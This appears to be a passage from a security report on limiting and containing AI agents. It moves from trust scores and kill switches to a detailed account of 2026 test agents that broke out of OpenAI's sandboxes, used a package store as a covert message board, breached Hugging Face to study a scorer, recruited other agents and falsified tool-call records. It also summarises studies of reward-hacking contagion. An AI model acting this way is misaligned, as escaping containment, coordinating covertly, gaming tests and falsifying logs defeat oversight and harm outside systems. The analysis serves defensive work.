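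Suresh and Gao limit the permission an agent can pass on when it delegates. The agent passes on a signed token for the same action on the same resource. This token can't allow more calls than the parent's token or outlast it, and it must allow fewer further handovers. For example, a refund agent with permission to make ten payments in the next 30 seconds could let a helper make five in 20 seconds. The operator should also check that several helpers together can't exceed the parent's limit of ten payments.

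### What resets a trust level

A trust level should go back to its starting point, or at least be suspended until fresh tests, after any change that makes the old record a poor guide:

- a new model, including an update under the same name
- a new prompt, configuration or set of tools
- a new kind of task or a new source of input
- a security incident, or signs that an attacker's text has reached the agent's memory

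AWS retests an agent after each change to its prompt, configuration or tools. The retailer should also restart the 50-action window, or the new version will keep the old one's score. Schachter raises uncertainty when the model changes. After one provider's update, an agent's emails got worse, and the system took up to two weeks to return the agent to drafting emails for approval. A refund agent could make 7,000 payments in that time, so restarting the window is safer than waiting for the score to fall.

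Outside suppliers can change an agent too. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway stores a fingerprint of each tool's description when staff approve it, and blocks the tool if the description later changes. The design also labels each memory with its source. Without these labels, an instruction that an attacker planted in the restricted pool could move up with the agent at promotion.

Resets are hardest for agents that learn as they work, because these agents change a little with every task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that such an agent should keep its authority only as long as current evidence justifies it. An operator could keep the agent's learned state fixed between scheduled tests.

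### Emergency stops

An emergency stop takes away an agent's permissions without waiting for a score. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends having a way to halt agents, among other controls. AWS's version is a single rule that denies every tool call. The gateway usually applies it within seconds, and it requires no redeployment.

The gateway can stop only the calls that pass through it. A slow database query that has already started may carry on, as may code in the agent's sandbox. Podala Narasimha's kill switch therefore has four parts:

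1. Revoke the agent's identity and credentials.
2. Reduce its running copies to zero.
3. Cut off its network.
4. End its sessions at the gateway.

The retailer should also cancel the agent's running queries and pending refunds, and stop its helpers. It should revoke credentials instead of rotating them, because Microsoft's specification allows the old credential to keep working briefly after rotation. Staff need to rehearse the procedure, including how they will issue refunds while the agent is off.

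A fault in the scoring system can undo a demotion. Microsoft's specification requires trust checks to fail closed, but a failed score lookup returns the default of 500, the level at which the toolkit generally permits actions. An agent demoted to 200 could regain permissions while the score database is down, so a missing score should count as zero.

Restarting an agent should require a person's approval. Under Microsoft's calibration guide, someone has to reinstate a quarantined agent, which returns with a score of 300. Scores can rise by at most 50 points a day, so the agent needs at least eight days to reach the Trusted tier.

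### Earned trust or permanent limits

Supporters of earned trust argue that fixed limits waste good agents. AWS points out that read-only access leaves most of an agent's value unused, and Schachter says that a person who must approve every draft is still managing every task. Fixed limits also don't tighten when an agent starts making mistakes, which is why *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, calls permissions set in advance hazardous. The survey proposes allowing an action only if the action's risk is below the current level of trust. The risk is the highest of three ratings: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread. Low ratings on two of these therefore don't offset a high rating on the third.

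In Podala Narasimha's design, by contrast, an agent can never earn looser limits through its record, however long. If an attacker controls the agent, the attacker chooses its next action, so its past behaviour is irrelevant. Limits therefore depend on the action and where it happens. An agent can read anywhere and change things freely in a development system, but it needs approval to change anything in the live system and can never delete anything there.

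In government guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend using trust scores and increasing agents' autonomy gradually, but they would still restrict agents to low-risk tasks.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the main danger is error or attack. A good record is evidence that errors are rare, but it provides little evidence about attacks. If the chance of a successful attack is high enough on its own to justify restricting an agent, no record of ordinary work can justify promoting it.

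For the retailer, that threshold was 0.4%. The inbox agent would probably be well above it if it had access to the customer database, because anyone can email the agent repeatedly. Its limits should stay in place until somebody finds a much better defence. The analytics agent reads almost nothing written by outsiders once the retailer removes gift messages and delivery notes. The main danger is then error, so a good record is a reasonable basis for promotion.

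An operator can also apply both approaches to one agent. Suresh and Gao's system blocks payments to any recipient whose name appears only in untrusted text, whatever the agent's trust score. With GPT-5.4, no attacks succeeded on either of two benchmarks. Across the models tested, the protected agents' task completion rate under attack stayed within about 4 percentage points of the unprotected agents' rate. Each result comes from a single run, and the system was tested only as a whole, so the results don't show how much the trust score contributed.

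The retailer could set a permanent limit for each agent and let its record decide what it may do below that limit:

| Agent | Permanent limit | What a good record could earn |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics | No text written by customers | A place in the standard pool, where it can make changes that staff approve |
| Inbox | Staff send every reply | A larger quota of drafts |
| Refund | £200 a refund, to the original card only | Fewer spot checks |

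## Does containment hold? The 2026 break-out at OpenAI

A permanent limit protects the retailer only while the agent stays inside the pool that enforces it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in isolation reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI has published a technical report on the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public details from their findings. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its response to the incident from the investigation, so the evidence on those comes mostly from OpenAI.

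### Four premises

The argument that a pool limits damage rests on four premises:

1. The boundary withstands the agents inside it.
2. No shared service leads out of the pool.
3. The agents inside act separately.
4. Someone responds when an agent hits a limit.

If the boundary withstands attack and no service offers a way around it, an agent can damage only what the pool contains. If agents act separately, an escape is possible only if one agent can manage it alone. A quick response limits how long any agent can keep trying. An operator who can rely on all four conditions can work out the worst case in advance from the agents' permissions, as the retailer did for its refunds.

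The four premises also support one another. A weak boundary may be good enough if somebody steps in after the first attempt to cross it, but all four premises failed at OpenAI.

### From a missing file to Hugging Face

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container. Agents got software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally, and many of them logged in with the same credential.

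On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in the store asking any other agent to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. They didn't have to break into anything, because the shared credential let them write files there. OpenAI gives this account of what followed:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
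|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store, partly using information from the board | An internal team noticed the board and some forbidden internet access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store and scanned the research network | Responders traced an alert to a running evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Sent so much traffic that the store went down | Found the takeover, rebuilt the store and removed the shared credential from new workloads |
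| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new board | Resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Stopped the evaluation after a new alert and made the connection to Hugging Face |

The evaluation was ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

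The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to control over several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

Impossible tasks explain much of this behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they also were to join the board.

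Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to generate the answers, but their reasoning shows they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted those answers on the first day.

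An operator can reduce agents' incentive to cross the boundary by giving them an acceptable way to fail. If a manager asks the retailer's analytics agent for customers' names, which its masked data doesn't contain, the agent should be able to report that the names are missing without lowering the score that decides its promotion.

### How well the boundary held

On 9 July, two agents separately broke out of their sandboxes and took full control of the virtual machines around them. One then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent got past those controls through the package store, which OpenAI had opened for installing software, so this failure doesn't show that the virtual machines themselves were weak.

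On 19 July, other agents escaped from one of the store's containers through a flaw in the Linux kernel and then moved into connected systems. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the store in early July without patching this flaw, which had been public for weeks.

Operators sometimes believe an agent is contained when it isn't. Willison reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. In one case Claude uploaded malware to a public package index, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour before the index removed it.

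Tests since July suggest that ordinary boundaries are getting weaker relative to the models. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) describes asking GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the model for security work, to escape from a virtual machine on a Linux computer. It escaped three times, first by using published flaws in the host's kernel. After Dinaburg installed every update, the model used published flaws whose fixes hadn't yet reached the update system. When Dinaburg then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the newest source code, the model found several flaws that nobody had reported. It worked for hours with little help, although Dinaburg had to restart the computer when it froze.

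One person ran this test, using a general-purpose virtual machine that simulates far more hardware than a stripped-down one such as Firecracker. Dinaburg notes that even giving the machine a display adds code to attack. The result is good evidence against relying on a default installation, but it doesn't show how long a stripped-down virtual machine would withstand attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) covers its hardest network so far, which has stronger security controls than the earlier ones and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.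 That result implies a true success rate of at least 78% on that network, at 95% confidence.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The test also measured breaking into a network, which isn't quite the same as breaking out of a pool. But a pool has the same kinds of outer defences, such as login systems, network rules and patched servers. An operator who relies on those alone should expect a model like these to get through if it tries for long enough and nobody intervenes.

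Models still often fail against harder targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on challenges that use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard ones, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the top category.

In all three tests, people asked the model to attack and gave it the tools to do so. The results therefore matter less for the retailer's analytics agent as long as it has only a query tool.

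### The package store as a way out

OpenAI had blocked direct internet access for most of these agents, but the store could fetch packages from the internet, and the agents found ways to make it fetch other things. The container and the network rules both let traffic through to the store, so having two layers of defence did not close this route.

Suppose each of two layers fails against 1 attack in 100. If they fail for unrelated reasons, only 1 attack in 10,000 gets through both. But if both fail whenever the store does, as many as 1 in 100 can get through, in which case the second layer adds nothing. For this reason, OpenAI now calls for independent controls.

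The repairs of 5 and 6 July removed the shared credential and blocked the known flaws, but agents could still use the store. Within two days they had a new message board, this time writing messages as folder names. Wijk and colleagues found that this needed only permission to install packages. An account that seems read-only may therefore still be able to leave messages. The retailer should test what each agent's account can write, including folder names, search histories and error logs.

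The store also connected agents that never ran at the same time. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting each sandbox after its session doesn't prevent this if agents can save data somewhere that outlasts the session, such as the retailer's ticket system.

Agents can also use a message board outside the operator's systems. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work on tasks together. One account imitated the wiki's administrator by replacing a letter in the name with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. An agent that can write to people may also get out through them. Moody describes an incident during AISI's own security tests in which agents created fake human identities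 and used them to deceive people. AISI had been comparing two simulated networks, with seven models and 122 runs.

### Agents that worked together

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but gave helping the other agents as a reason to join.

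Sharing discoveries can make escape far more likely. Suppose, again for illustration, that an escape takes three steps and each agent has a 1% chance of discovering any given step. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of finding all three, so if 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any of them escapes is about 0.12%. If they post what they find, only one of the 1,200 has to discover each step, and escape is almost certain. Real discoveries aren't independent, and agents can misread or ignore one another's posts, so the true gap is probably smaller. Even so, an operator who tests agents one at a time would badly underestimate the risk.

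Sharing also made new kinds of experiment possible. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. It appointed "recruiters" to find agents with little of their budget left and persuade them to try something that might end their run. A per-agent quota doesn't prevent this, and the recruiters were looking for agents that had nearly used theirs up.

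The internal model had unusual training, so its behaviour might not be typical. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads among ordinary released models, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault. It cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

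Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In the main team experiments, agents could see a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it (34%) cheated too. This supports hiding rejected work from other agents, as Paperclip does with its placeholders, rather than just labelling it.

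Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the record already included an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Starting a new conversation also reduced cheating. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the old one's notes, the rate was 39%. The retailer already starts a new sandbox for each session and should start a new conversation too.

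Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the version or the task.

The experiments are limited evidence about pools. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The agents were also supposed to read one another's work, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find a channel first. In both cases, an agent had a task it couldn't complete honestly and could see how another agent had got around it.

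### Alerts that didn't stop the run

OpenAI had at least two early chances to respond. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, responders knew that agents were using the store both as a message board and as a route into the network. The monitoring worked that time, and the investigators roughly understood what was happening, but they let the run continue. When the store went down a week later, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't understand that agents were communicating.

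False alarms make such decisions more likely. Suppose ten out of 100,000 runs are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones raises about 1,009 alerts, of which only nine are real. A reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right more than 99% of the time. Alderson argues that "detection is not containment" and quotes Anthropic's admission that its reviewers had dismissed some flagged training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for too long.

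The records that responders rely on can also be wrong. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues analysed, agents had made some tool calls look different from what ran. All the cases they found were small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but the outside investigators found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both reports may be right if they refer to different logs. Either way, a record that the operator makes outside the sandbox, as Airlock's supervisor does, is safer than one made inside.

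Hugging Face itself detected the attack, using language models to sort through its security alerts. When it investigated, the safeguards on the commercial models it first tried blocked analysis of the logs because they didn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. An operator that plans to use AI in an emergency should check beforehand that the model will do the work.

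### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the evaluation and cut most outgoing traffic from its research containers. It later removed the package store from that environment altogether. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the internal model. Its longer-term changes address each of the premises:

| Premise | Change | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary holds | High-risk and untrusted code runs in virtual machines | Capable models have escaped from ordinary ones |
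| No service leads out | High-risk work gets no direct or indirect internet access, except to a service that supplies stored web content. Two independent layers of network controls apply, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster | The service with the stored content is itself shared |
| Agents act separately | Training and tests cover messages through unapproved channels | OpenAI reports no results yet |
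| Someone responds | Monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and staff are on call at all hours | Staff can still misjudge an alert |

The new rules make an exception for stored web content. In May, agents used an earlier web service of this kind to write to Hugging Face, although OpenAI had intended it as a controlled way to read the internet. The new rules are stricter, since live fetching now needs case-by-case approval and is banned for high-risk work.

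The most useful change is probably that the safety, security and research teams are now expected to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert about it and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the run continue without having shown that it was harmless. The rule is practical only if serious alerts are rare, because a team that received a thousand a week would soon be pausing everything or looking for reasons not to.

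OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something. Together, the two periods allow up to an hour before a pause. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents needed many hours. It might be too slow for the retailer, because a hijacked refund agent with only a daily cap could pay out its full £100,000 in that hour. An hourly cap of 30 payments would limit the loss to £6,000.

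OpenAI is still building the tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once and to stop a run automatically when nobody answers an alert. It believes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement already knowing the details of the attack, and the June alert came much earlier than this one would have.

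The changes haven't ended the problem. An agent used internet name lookups to reach an outside chatbot, and this time OpenAI responded by pausing training of its latest internal model in late September, as Green notes.

### Is a sandbox enough?

One view is that OpenAI's sandbox was poor. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, thinks an open-weight model from 2025 could have escaped in much the same way with the right tools, and that people were surprised only because they expected OpenAI's sandboxes to be better. On this view, the boundary and the package store failed because of how OpenAI had built them, and containment could still work in a better-built pool. The shared credential and the unpatched kernel support this view. The previously unknown flaws that agents found in the store count against it, because even good maintenance can't fix a flaw that nobody knows about.

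Dinaburg disputes the premise that the boundary holds, at least for an ordinary virtual machine and a model with strong hacking skills. Schneier (2026) agrees in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* but adds no evidence. Dinaburg advises treating such an agent like a skilled and persistent human attacker, against whom an organisation would never rely on one barrier.

The OpenAI agents ran in separate sandboxes, yet instructions left in a shared store changed what other agents did. Green argues that replacing the store with email, Slack or shared documents, and the test agents with people's personal assistants, gives "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm here is a message that copies itself from one victim to the next. OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on such messages, though Green had not seen one in the wild. A stronger virtual machine wouldn't stop messages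 sent by approved routes.

The retailer's inbox agent could be a link in such a chain. A customer's hijacked assistant might send an email with hidden instructions, and the agent might copy them into its draft reply. Staff send every reply, so the instructions would reach the next assistant only if a person missed them. Plain-text replies would help staff catch the instructions because there would be fewer places to hide them.

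Alderson's objection concerns the response. An alert protects nobody until someone acts on it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had ignored real ones.

Others accept that any of the premises can fail and want to make agents less likely to test them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic both combine containment with monitoring and with training for better behaviour. There is some evidence that measures beyond containment help. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the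 dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI tested.

A hundredfold reduction is large, but it would still leave seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and one can be enough for an attack. Fewer than seven might have attacked, though, because the board might never have become active with so few willing agents.

Models that review agents' actions can also fail. The researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code that worked about 80% of the time despite auto mode, the classifier that had stopped all 720 attempts in Anthropic's published test. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison agrees with Rehberger that anyone who might attract a determined attacker should run agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, keep credentials out of it and monitor what happens. Neither treats a well-behaved model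 as a substitute for the sandbox. The dispute with OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore mostly about how much extra access a well-behaved, well-monitored agent should get.
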